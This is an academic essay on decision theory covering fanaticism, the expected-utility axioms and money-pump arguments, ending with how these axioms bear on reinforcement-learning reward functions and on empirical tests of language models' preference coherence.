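Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed in 1714 that we treat very small probabilities as zero, and the philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have recently defended versions of this. It fits how people normally behave, but the simple version fails. If a lottery has a million equally likely prizes and we ignore any outcome with a chance below one in 100,000, we ignore every prize. The result also depends on how finely we describe outcomes. A 1/2 chance of ten happy years counts fully as a single outcome, but not at all if we split it into the countless slightly different ways those years could go, each too unlikely to count.

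Beckstead and Thomas construct a better version, tail discounting. It ignores the best and worst outcomes of each prospect, up to a small total probability at each end, except to break ties. Its verdicts no longer depend on how we divide up outcomes, but the threshold still causes problems. If the probability of creating 10⁸⁰ lives is just below the threshold, that prospect is never better than one whose probability of creating a single life is just above it, even if the two probabilities differ by a trillionth of a percent. And if the threshold is 0.00001, tail discounting doesn't rule out a fanatic's gamble with a probability of 0.000011.

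Discounting gives up the independence axiom. Suppose an agent ignores outcomes with probabilities below one in 10,000. She prefers a 1% chance of saving 10 million people to saving one person for certain. Now suppose each option is available with a probability of only 0.5%, and nobody is saved otherwise. The first option becomes a one-in-20,000 chance, which she ignores, so she now prefers the second, a one-in-200 chance of saving one person. This reversal resembles the common ratio effect, though people who show that effect are not usually ignoring any outcome. Kosonen regards the resulting vulnerability to money pumps as a difficult challenge for discounting.

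### Denying continuity

One can also avoid fanaticism while keeping completeness, transitivity and independence. Suppose someone compares options first by their chance of giving her at least one more year of life, and uses the number of years only to break ties. She refuses the devil's first offer. Her preferences violate continuity, because she prefers ten years to one, but no mixture of ten years and immediate death is as good to her as one year for certain. But she is extremely timid. She would still refuse if the devil cut the probability by only one part in 10¹⁰⁰, and she could never cross a road to pick up a $10 note.

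Fanatics themselves have a reason to deny continuity because, as Beckstead and Thomas argue, fanaticism about finite payoffs leads to fanaticism about infinite ones. However many happy years a fanatic is guaranteed, she would prefer even a tiny chance of some larger finite number. The same chance of living happily forever is at least as good. So she prefers any chance of eternal happy life to any finite life for certain, and no probability above zero makes the two equally good.

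Kosonen raises a separate doubt about the standard axioms, based on events that are possible but have zero probability. For instance, a dart might hit one exact point on a board, although the probability of hitting any particular point is zero. Suppose one option gives you a prize for certain, and another gives you the same prize plus a bonus if the dart hits that point. The second option is never worse and might be better, so dominance favours it. By continuity, some mixture of the second option and nothing should be as good as the sure prize. But every such mixture adds a positive probability of getting nothing, in return for a bonus with zero probability. This is a cleaner objection to continuity than the devil's offers, because it doesn't involve enormous payoffs. Ignoring events with zero probability answers the objection, but requires a small exception to dominance.

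### Tarsney's middle position

One can deny that rationality requires fanatical preferences without claiming that it forbids them. Tarsney (2023) defends a position between the two in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*. He starts by observing that real choices are rarely between a sure good and a tiny probability of an enormous one. A voter's candidate might have a 50% chance of winning, which her vote raises very slightly. Someone who dislikes fanaticism should also dislike giving up a sure benefit for a tiny *change* in probability, whatever the initial probability.

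Bounded utility does not prevent this. Suppose the utility of a world with n happy lives is n/(n + 1,000,000). Suppose also that the world will contain a trillion happy lives unless a catastrophe, which has a probability of one in a million, leaves none. Adding 1,000 lives whether or not the catastrophe occurs raises expected utility by about 10⁻⁹, nearly all of it from the case where the catastrophe occurs. Lowering the probability of the catastrophe by one in 100 million raises expected utility by about 10⁻⁸. The agent should therefore give up a certain gain of 1,000 lives for that tiny reduction in risk. Tarsney raises the same objection to tail discounting, which has no effect on small changes to middling probabilities.

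A strict anti-fanatic would say that some sure improvement always outweighs a small enough shift in probability, however much is at stake. Tarsney proves that this view leads to circular preferences, assuming only that any outcome could be better and that a better outcome for certain is preferable to a worse one. His construction works with any threshold, but it is easiest to follow if we treat 1/4 as a small probability. Each row of the table adds one unit to every state and then subtracts four from one state.

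| Prospect | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| A again | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The anti-fanatic must prefer B to A, because B offers a sure improvement of one unit and A is better only in a state with probability 1/4. For the same reason, she prefers C to B, D to C, and A to D. With a threshold of one in a billion, her preferences still form a cycle, but it takes a billion steps.

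Tarsney concludes that people who dislike fanaticism should allow incomplete preferences. An agent offered a sure good or a long shot at something vastly better may prefer neither without being indifferent between them. On this view, the devil's offers are so hard to assess because there may be no fact about which trade goes too far. The view rejects completeness, which was already doubtful for options as different as literacy and longer life. Tarsney acknowledges that if preferences were both complete and transitive, his argument would support a weak form of fanaticism, so his position depends on rejecting completeness.

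The view gives less guidance than its rivals. A philanthropist who has no preference between saving 1,000 people and slightly reducing the risk of extinction must still spend the money on something, and she cannot use her preferences to decide between the two.

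## What breaking an axiom costs over a series of choices

Someone who dislikes an axiom's verdict in one case may still have good reason to keep the axiom. Kosonen mentions two defences of the standard axioms: they seem right, and people who break them may make a series of choices that is certain to leave them worse off than they had to be. The second defence is more useful in a dispute about cases, because the first only sets one intuition about gambles against another. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) develops the second defence for each of the four axioms.

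### Paying to get back to the start

In an example from 1955 that Gustafsson retells, a professor can have one of three contracts. Contract A makes her a full professor at $5,000 a year, B an associate professor at $5,500, and C an assistant professor at $6,000. She prefers A to B and B to C, because each time the better title makes up for earning $500 less. But she prefers C to A, because $1,000 is too much to give up for a better title.

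She starts with A. She pays the dean $20 to swap A for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. She now has A again but is $60 poorer. The dean has used her as a money pump, and he can start again.

If she knows in advance what the dean will offer, she can avoid this loss. She foresees that if she accepts B, she will then pay to get A back. She prefers C to A, so she stops at C. She has paid $20, but she has a contract she prefers to her first one.

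Gustafsson therefore uses a different series, which also works against someone who plans ahead. The dean first offers to make contract A final for $20. If the professor declines, he will offer her B instead of A, and if she declines that too, he will offer her C. If she declines all three offers, she keeps A for nothing. She reasons backwards from the last offer, where she would take C over A. At the second offer she would therefore be choosing between B and C, and would take B. So her choice now is between A for $20 and B, and if she prefers A to B by more than $20, she pays. In Gustafsson's longer version, which repeats the pattern with small payments, she pays over $1 million for a contract she already had.

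### Allais's choices in two steps

The same method works against people who choose Gambles 1 and 4. The prizes are now $1 million and $5 million, and L is again a 10/11 chance of the larger prize and a 1/11 chance of nothing. In each of two decision trees, the agent has a 0.11 chance of reaching a choice between $1 million and L.

| | With probability 0.11 | With probability 0.89 | Plan she prefers beforehand |
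|---|---|---|---|
| First tree | choice of $1 million or L | $1 million | take the million (Gamble 1, not 2) |
| Second tree | choice of $1 million or L | nothing | take L (Gamble 4, not 3) |

Once she reaches the choice, she has the same two options in both trees. She therefore departs from her plan in the second tree if she prefers the million, or in the first if she prefers L.

The decision tree that causes trouble depends on how the agent evaluates risk. For Buchak's agent with r(p) = p² and utilities of 0, 1 and 2, L is worth (10/11)² × 2 ≈ 1.65, so she takes L. The weighted-linear agent who gives a weight of 12 to winning nothing values L at 20/22 ≈ 0.91, so she takes the million.

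This becomes a sure loss if the agent can pay to commit herself in advance. In the first tree, Buchak's agent foresees that she will choose L if she gets the chance, which leaves her with Gamble 2. If someone offers to commit her to the million for $100, she accepts and has $999,900 for certain. She could have had $1,000,000 for certain by refusing the offer and then taking the million herself. If her utility is proportional to money up to a million dollars, she would pay as much as $9,900 for the commitment, because Gamble 2 is worth 0.9901 to her. In the second tree, the weighted-linear agent would likewise pay for a commitment to L.

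This version doesn't work against an agent who is indifferent between L and the million. Gustafsson covers that case with an argument adapted from Howard Raiffa. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the agent gets Gamble 2 or Gamble 3. After the toss, she may pay $200 to exchange Gamble 2 for Gamble 1, or Gamble 3 for Gamble 4. If her preferences are strong enough, she will pay in either case. But a coin toss between Gambles 2 and 3 gives her the same chances as one between Gambles 1 and 4, namely a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing. Before the toss, she can therefore see that the exchanges will cost her $200 without improving her chances. If someone offers to cancel them for $100, she agrees, although she could have declined every exchange for free.

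The same trick works on Ellsberg's urn. A coin toss determines whether she gets the bet on black or the bet on red or yellow, so she has an even chance of winning whatever the colour drawn. She would pay to exchange the bet on black for the bet on red, and the bet on red or yellow for the bet on black or yellow, but her chance of winning would still be even whatever the colour.

### Sticking to the plan

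None of these people would lose anything if they made a plan at the outset and followed it. The philosopher Edward McClennen calls this resolute choice. If Buchak's agent were resolute, she would plan to take the million in the first tree and then take it, even though by then she would rather have L.

Gustafsson distinguishes six accounts of how someone could be resolute and finds none of them a plausible answer to money pumps. If the agent simply acts against her preference, she is irrational, because her preference already takes account of everything she cares about. One can reply that the plan serves her ends, since she would have done worse without it. But by the time she has to choose, she can no longer go without the plan from the start, and the alternative to following it is L, which she prefers.

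Adopting a plan might instead change her preferences. She then avoids the pump by giving up the preferences the argument targets, which Gustafsson counts as a success for the argument. Or adopting a plan might make her unable to deviate from it, like Odysseus tied to the mast. She then has an option that the original problem did not include, and we can make that option too expensive to be worth taking.

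Resolute choice nevertheless helps Allais's chooser more than it helps the professor. Allais's chooser can rank the available gambles in each tree, pick the best and stick to it. Being resolute can stop the professor from paying the dean, but she has no best plan to stick to, because for each of the three contracts there is another that she prefers.

### Letting past risks count

Mark Machina's approach allows Allais's chooser to follow her plan without acting against her preferences. In the second tree, she has just escaped an 89% risk of getting nothing, but in the first she never faced that risk. If the risks she has run matter to her, she may prefer L in the second tree and the million in the first. She then does what she planned in both, and has no reason to pay anyone to hold her to her plan.

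In Machina's example of past risks mattering, a mother can give a treat to only one of her two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than simply choose. If Abigail wins the toss, the mother prefers giving her the treat to tossing again. Gustafsson agrees that the mother is rational, but he explains her preference by counting Abigail getting the treat fairly and Abigail getting it unfairly as different outcomes. On this account, the example doesn't show that past risks matter in themselves.

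Allais's chooser needs a similar reason to care about a risk that is over. Regret may be one. If she would feel terrible about turning down a sure million for L and winning nothing, paying to have someone else commit her to L spares her that feeling. Gustafsson thinks that without such a reason, she makes the same mistake as someone who sits through a bad film because she has paid for the ticket. Her preference also has the odd consequence that if she forgot which tree she was in, she could not decide between the million and L until she found out what she would have won in a draw that can no longer affect her.

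The dispute is over what Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, the premise that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach. This closely resembles independence, since both require Allais's chooser to disregard the other 89%. A person who rejects independence because chances can complement one another has some reason to reject separability too, so the money pump does not give independence wholly separate support. But separability is the more plausible of the two. Before the draw, the other 89% might still happen, so the chooser can reasonably say that it affects how risky her whole position is, but that reason no longer applies once the draw has ruled it out.

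### Whether a sure loss proves irrationality

Gustafsson uses the exploiter to expose a fault in the agent's preferences, much as one might use a contrived sum to show that someone adds incorrectly. It therefore doesn't matter to his argument that hardly anyone meets an exploiter who knows their preferences and arrives with a prepared series of offers. For him, the fault shows when the agent pays, however little, for something she could have kept for free, although she knew every offer in advance.

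The philosopher Brian Hedden objects that choices can add up to a bad result without anybody being irrational. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. On Hedden's view, a person at different times is like the two players. Gustafsson replies that the players get the worse result because they want different things. The professor wants the same things throughout and knows what she chose earlier, so she should be able to coordinate with herself.

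This reply is good in the professor's case but less decisive against Allais's chooser. Her preferences over gambles also stay the same, but she faces different gambles before and after the draw. She does better by planning than by choosing afresh, and one can conclude either that her preferences are faulty or that she should not choose afresh.

### How the arguments depend on one another

Gustafsson defends the axioms in a fixed order, because most of his arguments rely on axioms he has already defended.

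| Axiom | Other axioms used | An important further premise |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | none | one should not risk getting a worse version of an available option when nothing preferable can come of it |
| Transitivity | completeness | a dominance principle, or a special case of transitivity itself |
| Independence | completeness, transitivity | improving one prize in a lottery improves the lottery |
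| Continuity | the other three | one should not pay a fixed amount for an arbitrarily small change in probability |

The argument against preferences that run in a strict cycle, like the professor's, doesn't assume completeness. But an agent can violate transitivity without such a cycle. Suppose she can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar in her coffee and two, or between two lumps and three, and is indifferent in both cases. She can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three. Gustafsson turns these preferences into a strict cycle by considering three gambles whose outcomes depend on which of three events happens.

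| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | 3 lumps | 1 lump | 2 lumps |
| Second gamble | 1 lump | 2 lumps | 3 lumps |
| Third gamble | 2 lumps | 3 lumps | 1 lump |

The first gamble gives her something better than the second if Event 1 happens, and something just as good otherwise, so by dominance she should prefer it. For the same reason she should prefer the second to the third and the third to the first. The dean's offers then work on her too. Gustafsson admits that this dominance principle may seem to assume part of what he later has to prove about independence.

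The argument against Allais's choices uses neither completeness nor transitivity. However, it supports only a weak version of independence, which Gustafsson shows is not enough to derive expected utility theory. To derive the theory, he must also rule out an agent who prefers A to B but is indifferent between A mixed with C and B mixed with C, and he needs completeness and transitivity to do so.

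For continuity, Gustafsson has only what he calls almost a money-pump argument. Suppose someone prefers two candy bars to one and one to none, but will not accept any chance of death for a second bar. She would pay the same amount to remove any chance of death, however small, so an exploiter could take her money in return for almost nothing. But she does get protection from a real risk, and if death is infinitely worse for her than losing a candy bar, she is paying for exactly what she wants. Gustafsson also describes a rule that violates continuity but satisfies the other three axioms and never leads to a sure loss.

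### Incomplete preferences

Much of this structure depends on completeness, the axiom that many people were already readiest to doubt. Suppose someone has no preference between life in the army and life in the priesthood, and would still have none if either came with a small pay cut. She gives up a place in the army for the priesthood, then gives up the priesthood for the army at slightly lower pay. She never chose an option she liked less than the alternative, yet she has ended up with a worse-paid version of the place she started with.

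She doesn't have to make the second swap, though, so Gustafsson needs a series in which she has to lose. He gets one by adding the premise about unnecessary risks.

1. She can take the army at slightly lower pay or go on.
2. She can take the army at still lower pay or go on.
3. She can take the priesthood at full pay or go on.
4. She chooses between the army at full pay and the priesthood at lower pay.

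At the last step she might choose either option. Going on at the third step therefore risks a worse-paid priesthood and offers nothing she prefers to the priesthood at full pay, so she would stop there and take the priesthood. At the second step, then, she would choose between the army at still lower pay and the priesthood at full pay, and again might choose either. Going on at the first step therefore risks the army at still lower pay and offers nothing she prefers to the army at slightly lower pay. So she takes the army at slightly lower pay, although she could have had the army at full pay by going on three times.

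Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who has proposed designing AI agents with incomplete preferences, denied in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that any theorem shows agents must satisfy completeness to avoid such losses. He is right about von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which assumes completeness and does not cover series of choices. He proposes that the agent should never choose an option she likes less than one she has already turned down.

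In Gustafsson's series, an agent who follows this policy cannot take the worst-paid army place at the second step, because she has already turned down a better-paid one. She also cannot take the worse-paid priesthood at the last step after turning down the priesthood at full pay. So if she goes on at the first step, she will end up with the army or the priesthood at full pay, and she no longer has any reason to accept the pay cut. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) formalizes the idea as a rule for agents with incomplete preferences and proves that the rule keeps them from following dominated plans.

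Gustafsson's premises conflict with this solution. Under separability, her earlier refusals don't affect what she can rationally choose now, so if her remaining options are the worst-paid army place and the priesthood, neither choice is irrational. He would accept that she may have a habit of honouring her earlier refusals, but not that rationality requires it. He maintains that she should avoid the risk even if she is certain that she will follow her habit.

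The last claim is hard to believe, because a person who knows that she won't take the worst-paid place runs no risk of ending up with it. Thornley's policy is also less demanding for her than resolute choice is for Allais's chooser. It never requires her to act against a preference, because it only selects among options that her preferences leave open.

The policy does make her choices depend on her history. Two people with the same preferences and the same remaining options may have to choose differently because they turned down different things earlier. And once she has given up the army at full pay for the priesthood, she will refuse every worse-paid army place, just as if she preferred the priesthood to them. Her preferences are still incomplete despite these refusals, even if an observer who saw only this series could not tell. The refusals don't commit her in unrelated choices, and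 a person with the same preferences could just as well have chosen the army over the priesthood.

### Ignoring small probabilities

Money pumps are a more serious problem for people who avoid fanaticism by ignoring small probabilities. Kosonen finds the pump based on independence the hardest to answer. It can be built from the preferences of the agent who ignores probabilities below one in 10,000 and prefers a 1% chance of saving 10 million people to saving one person for certain.

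Suppose she has a ticket with a 0.5% chance of letting her save one person. If it wins, she may exchange that rescue for a 1% chance of saving 10 million. She knows she would make the exchange, because a 1% chance is well above her threshold. But at the start, this gives her only a one-in-20,000 chance of saving anyone, which she ignores. So she considers the ticket worthless unless someone stops her from making the exchange, and she will pay a small fee to be stopped, even though she could decline the exchange for free.

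She could resolve to decline it. But if her ticket won, she would have to give up a 1% chance of saving 10 million people, a chance she now takes seriously, because the whole sequence had once seemed too unlikely to consider. That is harder to accept than a resolute Allais chooser's decision to take a sure million. Someone who avoids fanaticism by limiting utility keeps independence, so she does not face this pump.

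### The long run

The long-run argument also concerns a series of choices, but it supports maximizing expected utility directly, without relying on the axioms. Suppose a bet gives someone 3 units of utility on heads and takes away 1 on tails, for an expected utility of 1. If she bets once, she has an even chance of losing, but if she bets 10,000 times, her average gain per bet has about a 99.7% chance of being between 0.94 and 1.06.

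The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rational choice lists several limits on this argument. People choose a career or a spouse only a few times, and each choice involves different outcomes. The gambles may also affect one another. If one course of antibiotics fails, the next is more likely to fail, because resistant bacteria have spread. The utilities may not be additive either, since winning $1 million ten times need not be ten times as good as winning it once.

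The argument fails most clearly when a loss prevents any further bets. Suppose someone's utility is proportional to her wealth, and she can repeatedly stake all of it on a gamble that triples it with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves her with nothing. Each bet multiplies her expected wealth by 2.7, so she maximizes expected utility by accepting every time. After 50 bets, her expected wealth is more than 10²¹ times her starting wealth, but the probability that she has any money left is about 0.5%.

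The choice between saving the 1,000 and taking a one-in-a-million chance of saving 10 billion people is offered only once. If there were three million such choices, with independent chances, someone who always took the chance would have a 95% probability of saving at least 10 billion people, compared with 3 billion if she always saved the 1,000. That is a good reason to take the chance every time. But someone who has the choice only once will almost certainly save nobody if she takes the chance, and the likely result of taking it millions of times gives her no reason to accept that.

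### How much weight each axiom gains

If the premises of a money-pump argument entail an axiom, one's credence in the axiom can't consistently be lower than one's credence that all the premises are true. Gustafsson's argument against Allais's choices, which violate the independence axiom, has seven premises. Someone who has a credence of 0.95 in each, and treats them as probabilistically independent, has a credence of 0.70 that all seven are true. If her credence in the axiom was already 0.80, the argument gives her no reason to raise it. If it was 0.50, she has to raise it or trust some premise less. A supporter of Allais will probably trust a premise less. If she has a credence of only 0.50 in separability and 0.95 in each of the others, the lower limit on her credence in the axiom falls to 0.37.

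Looking at a series of choices supports transitivity the most, at least as a ban on strict cycles. A person with cyclic preferences loses money if she plans ahead, and she has no best plan to stick to if she is resolute. An intuition in favour of cyclic preferences has to be very strong to outweigh these problems, which is one reason to look for a response to the devil's offers that keeps transitivity.

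Independence gains some support, but how much depends on whether one accepts separability. If a person thinks that risks stop mattering once they are over, Allais's choices put her at a definite disadvantage, and she should keep them only if she is more confident in her judgement about the gambles than in that view. The choices do little harm to someone who is willing to be resolute, because she can carry out the plan she likes best.

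Money pumps give very little support to continuity, since an agent can violate it without ever facing a sure loss. If someone is confident that a small benefit is never worth any chance of a particular catastrophe, money pumps give her no strong reason to change her mind.

Sequential-choice arguments also give little support to completeness. Gustafsson's argument for it uses nine substantive premises, and a credence of 0.95 in each gives a joint credence of only 0.63. Thornley's policy also avoids the loss without requiring anyone to act against her preferences. Tarsney's way of avoiding fanaticism, which gives up completeness, therefore has less serious consequences over a series of choices than ignoring small probabilities, which gives up independence.

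## The axioms behind reward-maximising agents, and how current models choose

Anyone who writes an artificial agent's goal as a number to maximize assumes the axioms, usually without mentioning them. In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes its surroundings, acts and receives a number called a reward. Training makes the agent more likely to act in ways that increase its total reward.

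The designer decides what earns reward, so the method only suits goals that some reward function can express. According to the computer scientist Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximizing the expected total of some reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, points out that whether this is true depends on what one means by goals and purposes.

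### What a reward function assumes

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly which conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a preference relation over histories (sequences of observations and actions) and probability distributions on histories. If these preferences obey the four axioms, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives every history a utility. The agent's reward at each step could then be the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history so far.

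Such a reward may depend on everything that has happened, which an agent with limited memory cannot keep track of. Designers usually want a *Markov* reward, which depends only on the latest observation and action. For this, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Each step t must have a discount γ(t) between 0 and 1, such that putting t in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their utility by γ(t). The five axioms hold if and only if some reward r and discount γ give

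u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

When γ is 1, the axiom requires an agent with an even chance of two histories not to care which one begins with an extra step. If the histories are worth 10 and 2, and the step is an hour's wait that reduces the value by 1, the average is 5.5 either way.

Suppose a robot should water a plant on exactly one of two days. Watering today is better if it didn't water yesterday, and worse if it did. No Markov reward fits this goal, because a first step can shrink the difference in value between two ways of continuing but cannot reverse it. Letting the robot observe whether the soil is wet solves the problem, because the reward can then depend on that. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks have no Markov reward, and gives efficient algorithms that decide whether a task has one and, if so, construct it.

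The other four axioms are harder to repair by adding observations. A reward function can only encode goals under which any two outcomes can be compared (*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). If someone follows Tarsney in leaving some options unranked, no single reward function can express their goal.

Bowling and colleagues answer the objection that people often violate the axioms by distinguishing people's goals from how they behave in pursuing them. This explains careless slips, but not the case of people who stand by Allais's choices on reflection, because they endorse the pattern as part of what they want.

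### A limit on the chance of damage

Many ordinary instructions also conflict with independence. Suppose a designer wants a delivery robot to succeed as often as possible but never to accept more than a 1% chance of damaging something. The third option in the table, c, exceeds that limit.

| Option | Chance of damage | Chance of success | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0% | 50% | yes |
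| q | 0.9% | 90% | yes |
| c | 1.2% | 95% | no |
| Even chance of p or c | 0.6% | 72.5% | yes |
| Even chance of q or c | 1.05% | 92.5% | no |

The designer prefers q to p. But if each option has a 50% chance of being replaced by c, the limit rules out q's mixture and allows p's, so the preference reverses.

The goal also violates continuity. A mixture of q and c stays within the limit only if q has a probability of at least 2/3. Such a mixture is better than p, and every other mixture of q and c is worse than p, so no mixture is exactly as good as p. Bowling and colleagues reach the same two conclusions about goals that maximize one reward subject to a limit on another. In their example for continuity, they look for a mixture of the two worse options that is as good as the best one, which the axiom doesn't require. But they are right that such goals violate continuity.

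A large penalty for damage cannot produce the same behaviour. Suppose success earns 1 and damage carries a penalty of 40. Then q has an expected reward of 0.9 − 0.009 × 40 = 0.54, p has 0.50 and c has 0.47, which is the order the designer wants. But q's mixture has an expected reward of 0.505 and p's only 0.485, so the robot takes the mixture that the limit forbids. Any penalty above about 44.4 corrects this, but it also makes the robot prefer p to q. Expected reward obeys independence, so the robot prefers q to p exactly when it prefers q's mixture to p's.

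The penalty also fails if the robot may randomize between q and c. The best plan within the limit takes q with probability 2/3 and c otherwise, for a success rate of about 91.7%. With a penalty below about 16.7, the robot always takes c, and with a higher one it never does. At the threshold it is indifferent between q, c and every mixture of them, so no penalty makes it strictly prefer the plan the designer wants. Bowling and colleagues credit Csaba Szepesvári with showing that limits cannot in general be turned into a single reward.

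One can reply that the limit is the mistake. A penalty reflects how bad damage is, while the limit allows a 0.99% risk and forbids a 1.01% risk. The limit also gives different answers depending on when the robot applies it. It rules out the mixture containing q before the coin toss, but allows q once the toss has selected it. And a robot that accepts a 0.9% risk on each of 100 independent tasks has about a 60% chance of damaging something at least once. These are good reasons to prefer a penalty if one knows how bad damage is. A designer who doesn't know, or who has to comply with a regulator's limit, still has a goal that no reward for success and damage captures.

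The designer could keep the axioms by redescribing the outcomes. If a monitor estimates the risk of each action beforehand, the reward can penalize choosing a risky action whether or not damage follows. Taking an excessive risk then counts as a bad outcome in itself. This needs a reliable monitor, and the designer still has to decide whether it should assess single actions or whole plans.

Penalizing variability causes similar trouble. In another of Bowling and colleagues' examples, an agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses whether to receive another 0 or 1. Suppose it values a plan at the average total minus three times the variance. Always taking the 1 is worth 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75. Taking whichever number it didn't get the first time guarantees a total of 1, so that plan is worth 1. Bowling and colleagues blame the temporal axiom, and a reward that takes account of the first payment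 can produce the second plan. But the rule also violates independence, because it ranks a sure 2 above a sure 1 but a sure 1 above an even chance of 1 or 2.

### Agents that can run out of resources

A large penalty may have no effect if the agent stops before the penalty applies. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents with a budget that rises and falls with their rewards. An agent whose budget reaches zero earns nothing more but also owes nothing.

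In their example, an AI assistant's budget is the user's accumulated satisfaction, which stands at 10, and one round of the conversation remains.

| Reply | Possible rewards | Expected reward | Expected reward if losses stop at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Very detailed answer | 10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

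The assistant gives the very detailed answer, although the moderate one is better for a user who bears the whole loss. Raising the penalty from 100 to 1,000 doesn't change the assistant's choice, because it can lose only 10. Its choice would change if the reward for the neutral result of asking were raised from 1 to more than 9.

A long conversation has the opposite effect. With 200 rounds left, each worth about 7, a 5% chance of ending the conversation lowers the expected reward by about 70. An assistant with little satisfaction in reserve therefore asks for more detail until it has some to spare, and with a large enough budget it gives the moderate answer.

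These results apply to idealized agents that know all the probabilities and have only one resource. But they show that an agent can look reckless or timid while maximizing expected total reward and obeying every axiom. An observer who didn't know the budget or the number of rounds would mistake either behaviour for an attitude to risk.

### How consistently language models choose

Developers don't give large language models an explicit utility function, so researchers look for one in the models' choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, compiled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They asked 18 open-source and five proprietary models, all from 2024 or earlier, which of two outcomes they would prefer. They asked most questions ten times, presented each pair in both orders, and selected informative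 pairs instead of asking about all 124,750 possible pairs.

Because the answers vary, Mazeika and colleagues give each outcome a bell curve of utilities with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, for example, the language model should choose x about 84% of the time. These curves predicted held-out choices better for larger models. In the largest, fewer than 1% of randomly selected triples formed a cycle. Coin-flip answers would produce cycles in 25% of triples, so this is far from chance, although many triples must be as easy to rank as a kayak and an asteroid.

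Newer models give similar results. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to seven models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, in four domains: religions, animals, countries and policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and 88.9% in the worst of the 28 model-domain combinations. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), which used investment portfolios, most models satisfied completeness almost perfectly.

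Cycles are not always a sign of incoherence, however. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) points out that an agent may have several transitive rankings and use a different one each time. Suppose a model uses the orders xyz, yzx and zxy equally often. It will choose x over y two thirds of the time, and will choose y over z and z over x just as often. Its majority choices therefore form a cycle, although each ranking is transitive.

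Completeness is harder to test, because a model that has to answer "A" or "B" cannot decline to compare. Mazeika and colleagues take more decisive answers as a sign of completeness. Some models always pick the same letter when they have no clear preference, and averaging over both orders turns this into a 50–50 split, which improves the fit. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the split as indifference, but it could equally be incomparability, like that of the person who cannot rank the army against the priesthood. One could tell the two apart by slightly improving one option. An indifferent agent should then choose it, while an agent that finds the options incomparable might still have no preference.

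The portfolio study found the same bias in an extreme form. When both portfolios were identical, some models nearly always chose by label. On a scale where 1 means treating the two alike, Gemma 4 scored 0.000 and Qwen 3 14B 0.001, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.836. The choice makes no difference when the portfolios are identical, but the bias also appears when they are nearly identical. The study's weakest results were for "independence of irrelevant alternatives", which concerns the effect of adding further options and is not the independence axiom.

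### Tests with lotteries

Only choices under risk can test the independence axiom. Mazeika and colleagues gave models lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and compared each lottery's fitted utility with the average utility of its prizes. The gap was smaller in larger models. It also shrank when the lottery was a real uncertain event, such as an election, whose probabilities the model had to estimate itself.

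This test is stricter than the axioms. The fitted utilities come from how often a model chooses one outcome over another, and the axioms don't require that particular scale to average correctly over lotteries. The walker who averaged the squares of her desires obeys all four axioms, but she would fail such a test if it used her desires as the scale. A large gap therefore doesn't prove a violation, though a small gap shows that the model comes close to satisfying the rule on its given-value reading, with the fitted scale as the given value.

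*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested all four axioms directly on several small models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3 families. Models that reasoned before answering complied with the axioms more often than those that did not. But the questions on independence and continuity included an instruction to maximize the model's monetary gain, so they partly measured whether the model could follow that instruction.

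The tests were also easy to pass. One question offered a 67% chance of $30 or a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. The first option is better by stochastic dominance, so Buchak's agent would choose it too. To test continuity, Tak and colleagues varied the chance of $30 rather than $10 in steps of five percentage points and checked that the model switched only once between that gamble and a sure $20. An agent that refused any risk of getting only $10 would violate continuity but would also switch only once, when the chance of $30 reached 100%.

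An Allais-type test needs a pair of questions that people with different reasonable attitudes to risk would answer differently. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) gave human subjects two sets of 13 lottery choices that included such pairs, of both the common ratio and the common consequence kind.

Tak and colleagues also found that Qwen3-4B with reasoning, without any instruction to maximize money, switched sharply from the sure sum to the gamble as the gamble's expected value overtook the sum. If it did the same with Allais's gambles, it would respect independence by taking Gamble 2, whose expected winnings are 139 million francs, and Gamble 4. A proper test of this prediction should use unfamiliar numbers, because Allais's appear in many textbooks.

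Most of the models that Tak and colleagues tested strongly preferred an urn with equal numbers of red and black balls to one with an unknown mixture. This resembles Ellsberg's result but doesn't by itself violate Savage's axioms. The bet always paid on red, so a model might simply think that the unknown urn contains fewer red balls. To show a violation, one would also have to offer a bet on black and find that the model still preferred the known urn.

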